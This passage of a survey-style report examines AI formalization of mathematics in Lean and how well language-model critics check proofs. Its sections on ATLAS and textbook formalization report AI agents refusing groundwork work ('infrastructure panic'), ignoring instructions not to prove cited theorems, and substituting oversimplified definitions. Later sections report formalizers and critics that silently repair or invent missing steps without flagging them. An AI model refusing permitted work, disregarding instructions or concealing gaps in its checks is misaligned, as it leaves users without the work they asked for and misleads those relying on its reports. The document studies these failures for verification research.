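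Some translations have failed badly, though. In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 45,000 Lean declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote members of the Lean community who examined the results. Jack McCarthy looked at a book for which Meta reported 56% of the target statements as formalized and could not find one without a fatal error. In the algebraic geometry folder, Brian Nugent found that the system had proved exactly what was already in Mathlib. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, but mostly with other AI models. People who knew the subject found these failures quickly, which suggests that the cause was poor checking rather than a theoretical limit.

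### OpenAI's October release

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). A group can contain several papers, which is why some accounts cite 372 results and others 722 manuscripts. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, lists 40 groups in theoretical computer science, containing 73 papers. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI considers 63% of the 372 problems fully solved and has results for special cases of another 27%.

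Estimates of how much of this work has Lean code also vary. Leech and colleagues wrote on October 10 that 42% came with a complete Lean proof, but did not make clear whether they meant problems or papers. In the Xena Project post of November 12, Buzzard wrote that around 45% of the papers had some Lean code, which would be about 325 of 722. But the post also refers to 290 theorems with Lean code, and 290 is 40% of 722.

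Buzzard doesn't explain the gap. Two papers may share a theorem, or the figures may come from different dates, since OpenAI promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to add formalizations as it obtained them.

Buzzard estimates that about 38 of the 290 formalizations do not state the paper's main theorem, which leaves roughly 250 that do. If each of these belongs to a different paper, they cover about 35% of the release. He has the impression that OpenAI published while some formalizations were still incomplete.

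In one of the strongest cases, a paper proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Previously, nobody could exclude zeros from any strip of fixed width. The Lean statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, so Leech and colleagues see little room for trickery. But the written proof is 199 pages long, and the Lean code does not by itself show that the reasoning on any of those pages is correct.

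Papers without Lean code have less protection against errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. None of the three had Lean code. OpenAI had warned in its notes on the release that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". By October 10 the company had also repaired 14 other papers. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal for research at this level.

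Formalization might not have caught the sign error. If the theorems were false, the search for a Lean proof would have failed, and OpenAI might have noticed. If they were true for another reason, the system might have found a different proof and left the sign error in the paper. The refereeing system OSVerify found mistakes in eleven OpenAI preprints, but their main conclusions still held after revision, so a formal proof of those conclusions would not have exposed the mistakes.

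### Written proofs beside Lean code

The Ramanujan Challenge provides figures on how often a formal proof is accompanied by a correct written proof. A group at the Technion in Israel ran the competition in July and August 2026 and asked for proofs of formulas for constants such as π. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) analyze 137 submissions to the competition's eight main questions. People produced most or all of these submissions with AI. Every submission contained a written proof, and 120 also had code. Human graders judged the written proofs and the code separately, and found 54 of the written proofs correct, 30 partly correct and 53 seriously flawed.

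The written proof was correct in 49% of cases where the Lean code had no `sorry`, added axiom or similar gap, compared with 11% of cases where it did. Lean code without such gaps was therefore evidence that the written proof was correct, but it didn't guarantee it.

Some of that Lean code was inadequate, for example because its definitions did not match the problem. The reported percentages imply that 43 submissions had Lean code without gaps. The graders judged the code correct in 25 of these and the written proof correct in 21. So at least four submissions had correct code but a written proof that the graders did not fully accept.

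These figures don't show that formalizing a proof improves the written version. Participants chose their own tools, and those who could finish a Lean proof may have been better at the mathematics. One person graded each part, and the graders discussed submissions with Lean code before settling their verdicts, so the two grades were not independent. Of the submissions that relied on computer algebra, which manipulates formulas exactly but does not check a proof from axioms, 52% had correct written proofs, compared with 38% of those that included formal verification in Lean and 6% of those that relied on numerical checks.

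Sorani and colleagues also tested an automatic way to find mismatches between text and code. One AI agent summarizes the written proof and another summarizes the code, without seeing each other's material. A third agent lists the conflicts between the summaries, and a model then grades the submission using the summaries and the list. The researchers compared the grades three models gave with and without this extra material.

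With the aids, the models' false acceptance rate for written proofs fell from about 12% to 8%, but their false rejection rate rose from 28% to 36%. Their agreement with the human graders fell slightly, from 66.2% to 63.3%. For code, agreement rose from 54.2% to 63.3%, although grading every piece of code as partly correct would also have given 54.2%.

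## Where is formalization still impractical?

Lean cannot check a proof that nobody has formalized, and OpenAI released more than half of its October manuscripts without Lean code. A proof may lack formal code because nobody can express its claim in a formal language, because formalizing it would cost more than the result is worth, or because today's AI systems reached a time or budget limit before finishing. In pure mathematics the obstacle is usually cost, which fell sharply in 2026.

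| Project | Who wrote the code | Time | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | People | About 20 work-years | 500,000 |
| Sphere packing in 24 dimensions, March 2026 | AI | Two weeks | About 120,000 |
| Textbook on algebraic combinatorics, March 2026 | AI | One week | 130,000 |
| ATLAS (26 textbooks), May 2026 | AI | About a week per book | 484,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, August 2026 | AI | 11 days | 13 million |

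The Kepler conjecture is the three-dimensional version of the sphere-packing problem, and Maryna Viazovska solved the eight-dimensional version in 2016. As Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) recount in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*, Hariharan and Viazovska began formalizing the eight-dimensional proof in March 2024, and Gauss, an AI system from the company Math, Inc., finished the formalization in February 2026. According to Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026), Gauss needed five days for work the human team expected to take six more months. It then formalized the 24-dimensional case from the original paper alone.

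Line counts are only a rough guide to a project's size. Scientific American puts the 24-dimensional proof at about 120,000 lines, while Hales reports that the project generated about 500,000 lines, which pruning reduced to 200,000.

In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) used about 30,000 Claude agents to formalize a 500-page graduate textbook for roughly $100,000, or $200 a page. The total is an estimate because their logs did not show how much reread text was billed at a discount. They consider the cost comparable to or lower than the salaries of a human team, and think better coordination of the agents could reduce it by a factor of 3 to 10.

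They also estimate that formalizing 1,000 to 10,000 textbooks would provide the groundwork for stating most modern research theorems. At $100,000 per textbook, this would cost $100 million to $1 billion.

### Eleven days for Fermat's Last Theorem

Buzzard had a five-year grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents formalized the theorem in 11 days, generating about six billion output tokens (small pieces of text). Several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that records which theorems depend on which, so that each agent can see what to prove next.

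The agents worked faster than they had estimated. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, shows that on the fifth morning their shared plan allowed one to three weeks to finish proving a theorem by Barry Mazur. They finished that evening. They had estimated that a theorem by Kenneth Ribet would take months, but they proved the case they needed about a week later.

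Fermat's Last Theorem was a favorable case, though. Mathematicians had studied the proof for three decades, a well-organized exposition was available, and the agents adapted 106 files from earlier human projects. The author of a new preprint usually has none of these advantages.

### Subjects whose definitions are missing

Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, describe how Meta built ATLAS, its library of 26 formalized textbooks. The AI agents formalized 2,855 of 4,007 target statements, or 71.3%, and did not complete any of the books. The cost varied enormously from one subject to another:

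| Textbook | Statements formalized | Lines of code | Million tokens per formalized statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real Analysis | 98.9% | 2,224 | 3 |
| Elliptic Curves | 58.9% | 22,316 | 52 |
| Boolean Functions | 40.7% | 7,949 | 53 |
| Lie Groups | 40.0% | 50,594 | 613 |

(The token counts weight each type of token by its typical price.)

Mathlib covers most of real analysis, so the agents could often cite what they needed. The statements that took the agents longest often required theory that neither Mathlib nor the textbook develops in detail. Rammal and colleagues name differential geometry and partial differential equations as fields with large gaps in Mathlib. Min, He and colleagues (2026) likewise say that in any field without a formal library, the main work is to build the missing theory.

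Agents often handled such tasks badly. Some refused to start, arguing that the groundwork was too difficult, a response the researchers call "infrastructure panic". Others replaced a complicated object, such as a manifold (a space that looks flat at small scales), with an oversimplified definition, and the mistake then spread to the statements that used it.

This may explain Jack McCarthy's complaint about fatal errors in one of the books, apparently *Geometry of Manifolds*, the only one with a reported completion rate of 56%. ATLAS also counts a theorem as formalized even if its proof relies on another target statement whose proof is unfinished. The true completion rates are therefore probably lower than reported.

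The agents might have formalized some of the missing statements with more compute. The researchers stopped work on each book when further successes took much more compute, and used the compute on other books instead. The agents reached about the same completion rate for *Boolean Functions* as for *Lie Groups* with a twentieth of the total compute, so the rates partly reflect when each run ended. A correct theorem that is still unproved when the run ends counts as a false rejection.

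### Pictures and "vice versa"

Authors often explain a construction with a drawing, or prove one case in full and dismiss the other with "similarly", but Lean requires an exact definition and a proof of every case. In the combinatorics textbook, the hardest part to formalize was the Bender–Knuth involution, which the author explains over five pages with two worked examples and two drawings.

The construction changes a tableau, a grid of numbers whose rows never decrease from left to right and whose columns strictly increase downward. It exchanges the number of k's and (k+1)'s in each row, leaving aside any k that has a k+1 directly below it, and that k+1. Take a tableau with a single row and k = 1:

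- 1 1 1 2 becomes 1 2 2 2, by changing the two rightmost 1's.
- 1 2 2 2 becomes 1 1 1 2, by changing the two leftmost 2's.

The textbook's informal summary describes the first kind of change and covers the second with "and vice versa". But the two cases differ in which end of the block must change. Changing the two rightmost 2's to 1's in the second example would give 1 2 1 1, which is out of order.

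The agents wrote two definitions, and both were wrong. One picked the rightmost (k+1)'s, as in the faulty example, and the other ignored the rule about which numbers to leave aside. Other agents then proved every lemma that held for a faulty definition. When a lemma was false, they recorded a counterexample but did not trace the problem back to the definition.

The project still ended with all 340 target definitions and theorems formalized, so pictures made the work slower without making it impossible.

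### Proofs that rely on other proofs

A short paper can take a lot of work to formalize if it cites long ones. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 129 pages long, but it relies on deep theorems by other mathematicians. To formalize it in Lean, Claude had to prove these theorems too, at least in the cases the argument uses, because the finished proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's standard axioms.

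Adding a cited theorem as an axiom takes less work than formalizing its proof, but it gives weaker assurance. ATLAS permits this when a textbook states a theorem without proving it.

Gloeckle and colleagues avoided most of the problem by choosing a book with complete proofs and few outside dependencies. But their agents kept trying to prove theorems that the author had only cited, despite instructions not to. For example, they began to develop the theory behind Kasteleyn's formula, which counts the ways to cover a board with dominoes, and this took resources away from the book's own theorems.

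Formalization is harder when an author relies on a fact that specialists know but nobody has written down, because the AI system has no proof to translate and must find one itself.

### What two benchmarks measure

*MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to Meta's ATLAS, tests how well models translate graduate-level mathematics into Lean. It contains about 52,000 definitions, theorems, examples, exercises and proofs from 103 textbooks. Models had to translate definitions and statements but did not have to prove anything. The best results were 9.8% correct for statements and 16.7% for definitions. On about 700 items that depend on the longest chains of earlier definitions, the best model translated 2.6% correctly.

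These chains explain much of the difference between subjects. An item from a book on Lie algebras or quantum groups sits on top of about 50 layers of earlier concepts on average, compared with about six in set theory and logic. The models also translated 27.9% of definitions correctly when Mathlib already contained the concept, and 16.8% when it did not. (Both figures are above the 16.7% reported for all definitions. The paper elsewhere gives an overall rate of 20.3%, which fits them better.)

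However, the scores are a poor guide to what the best systems can do. Patel and colleagues tested openly available models, most of them small, and asked for a translation directly instead of letting an agent work on it for hours. For every model, less than 30% of the output compiled. In *Beyond Compilation*, about 95% of the newest models' statements compiled, although those came from different textbooks. The scores also rely on grading by an AI critic, which agreed with human labels on only 75% of statements and 80% of definitions in a separate test.

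A second benchmark, lean-eval, tests complete proofs. In Lean's introduction to it, the organizers ask for hard theorems, usually with known proofs, that can be stated mostly with Mathlib's existing definitions and perhaps a page of additions. A tool called Comparator checks every solution. The organizers hoped that most of the problems would be too hard for public models at launch.

ByteDance's Seed Prover led the Lean leaderboard around June 2026 with 45 problems solved, and by autumn Axiom Prover led with 264. The organizers accept new problems, so the two scores may not cover the same set, but the solved theorems are still impressive. They include the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which people proved only in 2025, and John Milnor's exotic sphere, a seven-dimensional space that is topologically a sphere but has a different notion of smoothness. Axiom Prover also proved that some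 knots cannot be deformed into their mirror images, a result from a field where mathematicians rely heavily on diagrams.

Together the two benchmarks suggest that finding a long proof is less of an obstacle than it was, at least for theorems already stated in Lean. But lean-eval largely leaves out subjects whose definitions Mathlib lacks, so its results don't show how well AI systems handle those subjects.

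### Who has the computers and the models?

Large formalizations require resources that few mathematicians have. Claude's Fermat run used an internal Anthropic research model. Even compiling the finished code required the 96-core machine that Anthropic lent Buzzard.

Smaller projects are much more accessible. Anthropic researchers used three consumer subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, which says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The agents again worked through Prove2Me and took three days.

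How much work a new formalization takes depends on whether it can reuse earlier ones. Buzzard told Anthropic that AI-written formalizations are now robust enough to build on. But Anthropic acknowledges that the Fermat code is not yet in a form Mathlib would accept, and Meta's agents formalized each ATLAS book separately, with little planning for how the results would fit together. Tau Ceti, the AI-written library that contains Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups, is one attempt to make formalizations easier to reuse. According to Lean's news page, people set its plans and AI reviews its code.

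Hales reports that Jared Lichtman launched a project in September 2026 to translate "all known math into formal code" and invited people to imagine the next trillion lines. A trillion lines would be about 77,000 times as much code as the Fermat proof.

### When the translation is the hard part

Formalization can be easy and still achieve little. Suppose that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents. A model that makes the same mistake could write this, with prices in cents:

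```lean
theorem ball_price (ball bat : ℕ)
    (total : ball + bat = 110) (difference : bat = 100) :
    ball = 10 := by
  omega
```

Lean accepts the proof, but the second hypothesis is wrong. It should be `bat = ball + 100`, which means the ball costs 5 cents. The only difficult step was turning the sentence into an equation. Once the equations are right, the arithmetic hardly needs a formal proof.

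Lean can check what follows from the equations in a model of traffic or an epidemic, but a person has to judge whether those equations describe the real situation.

Formalizing research mathematics can also take more effort than it is worth. Gloeckle and colleagues warn that people who formalize new research directly often write definitions that suit only one theorem, whereas a formalized textbook supports many later projects. If a minor paper belongs to a field that Mathlib barely covers, its author would have to formalize the groundwork just to check one result. The same paper might be easy to formalize a few years later, after others have extended the library.

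Some claims have no complete formal version. Axiom Prover has proved a formula for the energy of a dilute gas of particles called bosons, but the theorem concerns a mathematical model, and only experiments can show whether a real gas behaves that way. Likewise, Lean can check the calculation of an average from a table of measurements, but it cannot establish that the instruments worked or that the sample was representative.

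## How do language-model critics check a proof, and how well?

A critic can read a proof in any field, including fields whose definitions are missing from Mathlib. It can also point to the faulty sentence in the original text and explain the error, whereas Lean's error messages refer only to the Lean code.

A critic can sometimes support an objection with a counterexample. Suppose a proof subtracts one inequality from another and concludes from a < b and c < d that a − c < b − d. If a = 1, b = 2, c = 0 and d = 5, the conclusion becomes 1 < −3, which is false. The proof's author can check this in seconds without trusting the critic. An approval comes with no comparable evidence, so its value depends on how carefully the critic read the proof.

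### A single reading

In the simplest procedure, a model receives a problem and a proof and returns a verdict with an explanation. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested six models on AI-written, human-graded proofs for Olympiad-level problems. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct proofs a model accepts and the share of incorrect proofs it rejects. A model that accepts every proof scores 50%. Average scores ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

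The smaller models did worse mainly because they accepted more wrong proofs. When the researchers examined such cases, they found two common mistakes. Some critics repeated the flawed reasoning and approved it. Others made up an argument for a missing step without mentioning the gap, much as an AI system can silently repair a proof while translating it into Lean. In one prompt, the researchers used this habit by asking the critic to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

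### Reading step by step

A stricter critic judges each step in turn and stops at the first error. In ProcessBench, a test from December 2024, models had to find the earliest wrong step in each of 3,400 worked solutions to school and competition problems, or report that there was none.

Researchers have since moved on to complete proofs, where a later error may be more serious than the first. Suppose a proof has a typo in line 2 and divides by a number that may be zero in line 9. If a critic stops at line 2, the author can fix the typo and still have an invalid proof. The experts who annotated *AdvancedMathBench* therefore read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from those that a small correction can fix.

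Step-by-step instructions can also make a critic pedantic. In the experiments by Naik and colleagues, a strict prompt of this kind made models reject more correct proofs and lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%. The researchers suspect that a critic focused on single steps overlooks the wider structure that would resolve an apparent gap. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes an agent with a safeguard against this. The agent marks a step as verified only after working out why it follows, and if it flags an error, it must re-examine the step and can withdraw the objection.

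On *AdvancedMathBench*, which also grades a critic's reasons, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73.3% of the wrong proofs, but only 55.1% for reasons that matched the experts' analysis. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 37.9% of the wrong proofs and accepted 96.4% of the right ones. These proofs are harder to judge than most because the researchers selected ones on which a model's repeated verdicts disagreed.

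### Planted errors in Olympiad proofs

A critic can also grade a proof against a marking scheme, which gives the points for each part. In 2025, the Open Proof Corpus benchmark collected thousands of AI-written proofs that people had marked right or wrong, and a second benchmark, ProofBench, added grades from 0 to 7. Small open models have since caught up considerably with commercial ones. With a set of specialized prompts, Qwen3.5-35B outperformed GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on ProofBench when those two models read each proof only once. *ProofVerifier* (2026) reports that an open model with 8 billion parameters, trained to judge proofs, was competitive with commercial models on the paper's test set.

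The errors in these collections were made by AI models. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues instead added errors deliberately to correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). They picked a target grade for each new version and damaged the solution until it would earn that grade under the marking scheme. Logical gaps and misapplied theorems were the most common errors. Two experts graded the 48 resulting solutions. Their grades were identical 58% of the time and within one point of each other 85% of the time.

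The researchers then tested 20 models, counting four of them twice, with and without their thinking modes. None of the leading models of late 2026 were included. The researchers measured agreement with the experts by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, and which penalizes large differences most. The two experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. No model reached 0.70, even when it had a reference solution and the marking scheme and the researchers took the most frequent of 16 grades. Without those aids, the best model reached 0.53.

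The table shows average results for single readings. A positive grading error means that the model was too generous.

| Model | Agreement with scheme | Agreement without | Grading error with scheme | Grading error without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, thinking | 0.63 | 0.40 | −0.6 points | −1.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, better of two modes | 0.51 | 0.50 | +1.2 points | −0.6 points |
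| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, not thinking | 0.23 | 0.07 | +2.1 points | −2.5 points |

Two of these three graders scored solutions too generously when given the marking scheme and too harshly without it. This may be because the faulty solutions are edited copies of the reference solution, so most of the text matches when a model compares the two. The scores also measure grading, which is not quite the same as finding errors. A model that detects a gap but deducts three points instead of one counts as disagreeing with the experts.

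Results without aids are more relevant to research, since a new theorem has no marking scheme or reference proof. Reported accuracy is often higher when a reference is available. In *TCS-BENCH*, the critic is given a correct reference proof, and its verdicts matched those of experts on more than 90% of 100 proofs. The paper describes these proofs as held out but also seems to describe using them to tune the critic's prompt, so the figure may be too high.

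Ospanov and colleagues also propose a better way to grade, called MABGrader. A model first writes the best case it can for each grade from 0 to 7. The same model then acts as a judge and rates how fair one of these cases is, on a scale from 1 to 5. The method treats the choice of which case to examine next as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must decide which slot machine to try. In round t, it picks the grade with the highest value of

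average rating + c√(2 ln t / N),

where ratings are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, N is the number of times the judge has already rated that grade, and c is a constant. The second term is large for grades that the judge has rarely examined, so the method tries these too before settling on one.

MABGrader improved agreement by an average of 26.4% over ProofGrader, a grading method published with ProofBench. Agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.57 with Qwen3.5-27B but stayed at 0.66 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best of the four models tested. MABGrader needs a reference solution and a marking scheme.

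Building the 48 solutions took four months, so the researchers automated the work with a procedure called TROJAN. Claude Opus 4.6 receives a correct solution, the marking scheme and a target score for each part, and inserts errors to match those scores. It then reviews and revises the result until the errors pass two reviews in a row, for up to five rounds. When experts graded 50 of these proofs, their grade matched the intended one in 67% of cases and came within one point in 83%. Training on such proofs raised Qwen3.5-27B's agreement on synthetic examples from 0.36 to 0.47 when the model was given a marking scheme. Without one, its agreement after training was still only 0.06.

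### Combining several readings

A model may give a different verdict when it reads the same proof again, so many systems combine several readings. They can take a majority vote or reject the proof if any reading finds an error. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared the two rules and found that majority voting made almost no difference.

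Suppose a critic has a 30% chance of detecting a subtle error each time it checks a proof. With nine independent checks, a majority vote catches the error only if at least five checks detect it, which happens about 10% of the time. If a single objection is enough to reject the proof, the chance of catching the error is 1 − 0.7⁹, or about 96%.

When any objection is enough to reject a proof, each additional reading increases the chance of rejecting a correct one. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) points out that more readings can add objections but never remove any. The table below assumes that one reading accepts 30% of wrong proofs and rejects 10% of correct ones.

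| Readings that must all accept | Wrong proofs accepted, independent readings | Wrong proofs accepted, shared blind spot | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.3% | 19% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 20.0% | 41.0% |

With independent readings, false acceptance almost disappears, although five readings also reject two-fifths of the correct proofs. The third column assumes instead that 20% of the wrong proofs contain an error that the critic never notices, and that each reading has a 12.5% chance of missing the errors in any other wrong proof. One reading still accepts 30% of the wrong proofs, but more readings cannot bring false acceptance below 20%.

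Extra readings can then increase the share of accepted proofs that are wrong. If half of the submitted proofs are right, that share is 25% after one reading, 21% after two, and 25% again after five, because the added readings remove correct proofs and hardly any wrong ones.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out the general theory. Each reading removes the errors that are easy to notice, so the wrong answers that survive are increasingly the ones that fool the critic. In one example, half the answers are wrong and a reading misses 30% of the errors on average. If the readings were independent, 99.8% of the answers that passed five of them would be right. With a moderate correlation of 0.3 between readings, 95.3% would be right, so the share of wrong answers among those that pass is about 20 times higher than if the readings were independent. Han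 tested the theory on simulated data, not on proofs.

Real models do share errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models provided only about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The task was apparently to judge how two pieces of text relate, so the exact figures may not apply to mathematics. Voting can also strengthen a shared mistake. In *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), a study of step-by-step checking, majority voting lowered one model's score on a set of altered examples from 76.3% to 32.0%.

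Having a model read a proof several times is more useful if it looks for different things each time. Huang and colleagues have the model read the whole proof first, then concentrate on each half, then on each quarter, and stop as soon as it finds an error. On 1,000 Olympiad-level solutions, this reduced GPT-5-mini's false acceptance rate from about 34% to 18% but raised its false rejection rate from 8% to 15%.

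Some of the rejections counted as false were justified. The researchers examined 20 proofs that GPT-5-mini had rejected although the human label was "correct". Ten contained a critical error that the annotators had missed, and only four of the objections were nonsense. For Gemini 3 Pro, eight of ten such rejections were justified. By contrast, 18 of 20 objections by the small model Qwen3-30B-A3B were nonsense. Older benchmarks can therefore understate how well strong critics perform, because the labels contain mistakes that these critics find.

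Naik and colleagues vary the prompt instead. They used a coding agent to search for prompts that help an open model find the errors in 140 wrong proofs. With the strictest prompt, the model caught 108 of them, and with twelve prompts combined it caught nearly all. But with some of the prompts it also rejected more than a third of the correct proofs, so the final system is a compromise. It reads each proof twelve times, using eight different prompts, and accepts the proof if it passes at least eight readings. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on ProofBench from 75.5% to 85.2%.

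Another option is to use different models as critics. *Viva La Vida* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a system, built by a group at Berkeley, that searched for proofs of an open problem. Three models had to approve each proof, and the system counted a missing or unreadable reply as a refusal. In 10 of 12 checks, at least one model failed to give a usable reply, so no proof could have passed. When the panel did work, one model approved three supposed solutions that GPT rejected, so the system would have announced a solution three times if that model had been the only critic.

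### Proofs from university courses

In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) tested critics on more advanced mathematics. They collected 272 problems from ten fields at upper-undergraduate and early graduate level and had five AI models write proofs. Forty-eight experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs on a scale from 0 to 1, giving credit for any complete argument, whether or not it followed the reference solution. Seven models then graded the same proofs. A score of at least 0.9 counted as a pass, and the experts passed 67.7% of the proofs.

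| Judge | Proofs passed | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

(The two approximate figures follow from the others in the table and the experts' pass rate.)

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate came closest to the experts', but only because its errors partly cancelled out. It passed two-fifths of the proofs that the experts had failed and failed an eighth of those they had passed. A critic's overall pass rate is therefore a poor measure of its accuracy.

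The errors varied by field. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs an average of 0.36 higher than the experts did, and Qwen 2.5 Max scored them 0.30 higher. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 lower than the experts did. The researchers think the experts accepted proofs that skipped routine steps in standard integrals, while the models marked them down.

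The researchers also gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter marking scheme, which penalized the use of advanced theorems without proof. Its scores correlated with the experts' about as well as before (0.67, compared with 0.69), and the researchers conclude that more detailed instructions do little to improve a judge. Naik and colleagues, by contrast, found that prompts had large effects, possibly because their prompts changed how the critic read a proof, while the marking scheme changed what counted as a fault.

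### What biases a critic?

Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no tendency for models to favor proofs written by models from the same family. After they adjusted for proof quality and judge strictness, sharing a family with the proof's author changed a judge's score by between −0.014 and +0.033. In *BrokenMath* (2025), a benchmark that asks models to prove false statements, replacing an OpenAI judge with one from xAI barely changed the scores.

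A critic can judge its own model family fairly on average and still miss the kinds of errors it tends to make itself. Han cites a 2025 study in which 14 open models missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking themselves, but caught the same errors when someone else presented them. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) also cite evidence that models may judge their own solutions less well. They chose problems with known final answers for their benchmark, partly to reduce reliance on the judge.

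Critics can also give proofs undeserved credit for polished writing. In *QEDBENCH*, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick gave somewhat higher scores to proofs with denser mathematical typesetting, whereas GPT-5.2 Pro did not. The correlations were about 0.16, so typesetting accounts for less than 3% of the variation in scores. In *GTBench*, Nader, Aljabea and colleagues (2026) compared human and automated grades for graduate-level graph theory proofs and found that the two differed most on proofs that were wordy or nearly complete. The comparison covered only 11 problems, and some pairs of human graders agreed only moderately.

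There is less evidence on whether critics mark down valid but unfamiliar arguments. Gonzalez and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-V3's false rejections to proofs that depart from standard patterns, and suggest that Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 penalized correct algorithms for the same reason. These are interpretations of the scores, and testing them would require giving critics two correct proofs of the same theorem, one conventional and one unusual, and comparing the verdicts. If the bias is real, rejecting a proof when any reading raises an objection makes the bias worse, because an unusual proof must then pass every reading.

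## How often does each method accept wrong proofs or reject right ones?

Papers on the two methods use "false positive" in conflicting ways. In *LeanSide*, which describes a system that checks student proofs, it means a wrong proof that the system accepts. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that adds Lean checks to a critic, uses it for a right proof that the system flags as wrong and, elsewhere, for an unfaithful Lean statement that the system accepts. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a wrong step that turns into a provable Lean statement. This section instead uses "false acceptance" for a wrong argument that passes and "false rejection" for a right one that fails.

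### Where a formal pipeline goes wrong

A formal pipeline translates a written proof into Lean and reports whether Lean accepts the result. It can accept a wrong proof for any of these reasons:

- The statement drifted, so Lean checked a different theorem.
- The prover repaired the argument and left the mistake in the written text.
- The checker erred, because of a kernel bug or because part of the argument never reached the kernel.

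A right proof can also fail in several ways:

- The system produced no Lean text that compiles.
- The translation says something false, or something harder than the original.
- The translation is faithful, but the prover ran out of time.

A formal pipeline can fail to confirm many correct proofs even when each stage usually succeeds, because the stages' success rates multiply. Suppose a pipeline translates 80% of correct proofs into Lean code that compiles, 90% of those translations are faithful, and the prover completes 76% of the faithful ones. The pipeline then confirms 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.76, or about 55%, of the correct proofs.

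Models often repair errors when they translate a whole proof. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) made 2,637 small edits to competition problems and their solutions, changing a number or symbol or deleting the justification for a step. For example, where a proof goes from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 14, an edit might change the 14 to 16. A faithful translation would keep the 16, and Lean would reject it. But the seven models tested often restored the original content, and on one of the two problem collections they rarely kept edits to the proof. Four of the seven were theorem provers, trained to find a proof rather than to copy one. Rewording a correct proof could also change whether a model formalized it correctly, so some false rejections depend only on wording.

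A translator can silently correct errors even when it translates one step at a time. Cornish and colleagues took 12,784 steps from correct solutions and had a model alter each one to make it invalid. They translated both versions into Lean and used an automated prover to test whether each statement was true. If an altered step became a true statement, the translator had corrected it.

One altered step assumes 3ˣ = 5 and replaces the original's 45 with 51. Kimina, a model trained for formalization, declared x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the Lean statement was vacuously true. For the unaltered step, Kimina had correctly declared x as a real number.

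All four specialized formalizers in the study often made silent corrections. Goedel, which most reliably kept valid steps valid, made the most corrections on the three harder problem collections. General-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made far fewer. The researchers suspect that training formalizers to produce provable Lean teaches them to fix mistakes. Their method misses unfaithful translations that change a step's meaning without changing whether it is true.

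Statement drift can also produce many false acceptances if nobody checks for it. *Magenta* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that answers a problem, writes a Lean statement asserting the answer, and proves the statement. The test used the 30 problems of AIME 2026, an American competition with numerical answers. When the system could use any statement that compiled, it produced 11 Lean proofs, 5 of which certified a wrong answer. With a second model comparing each statement with the problem and requesting a new one if the two didn't match, the system produced 19 Lean proofs, all with the right answer.

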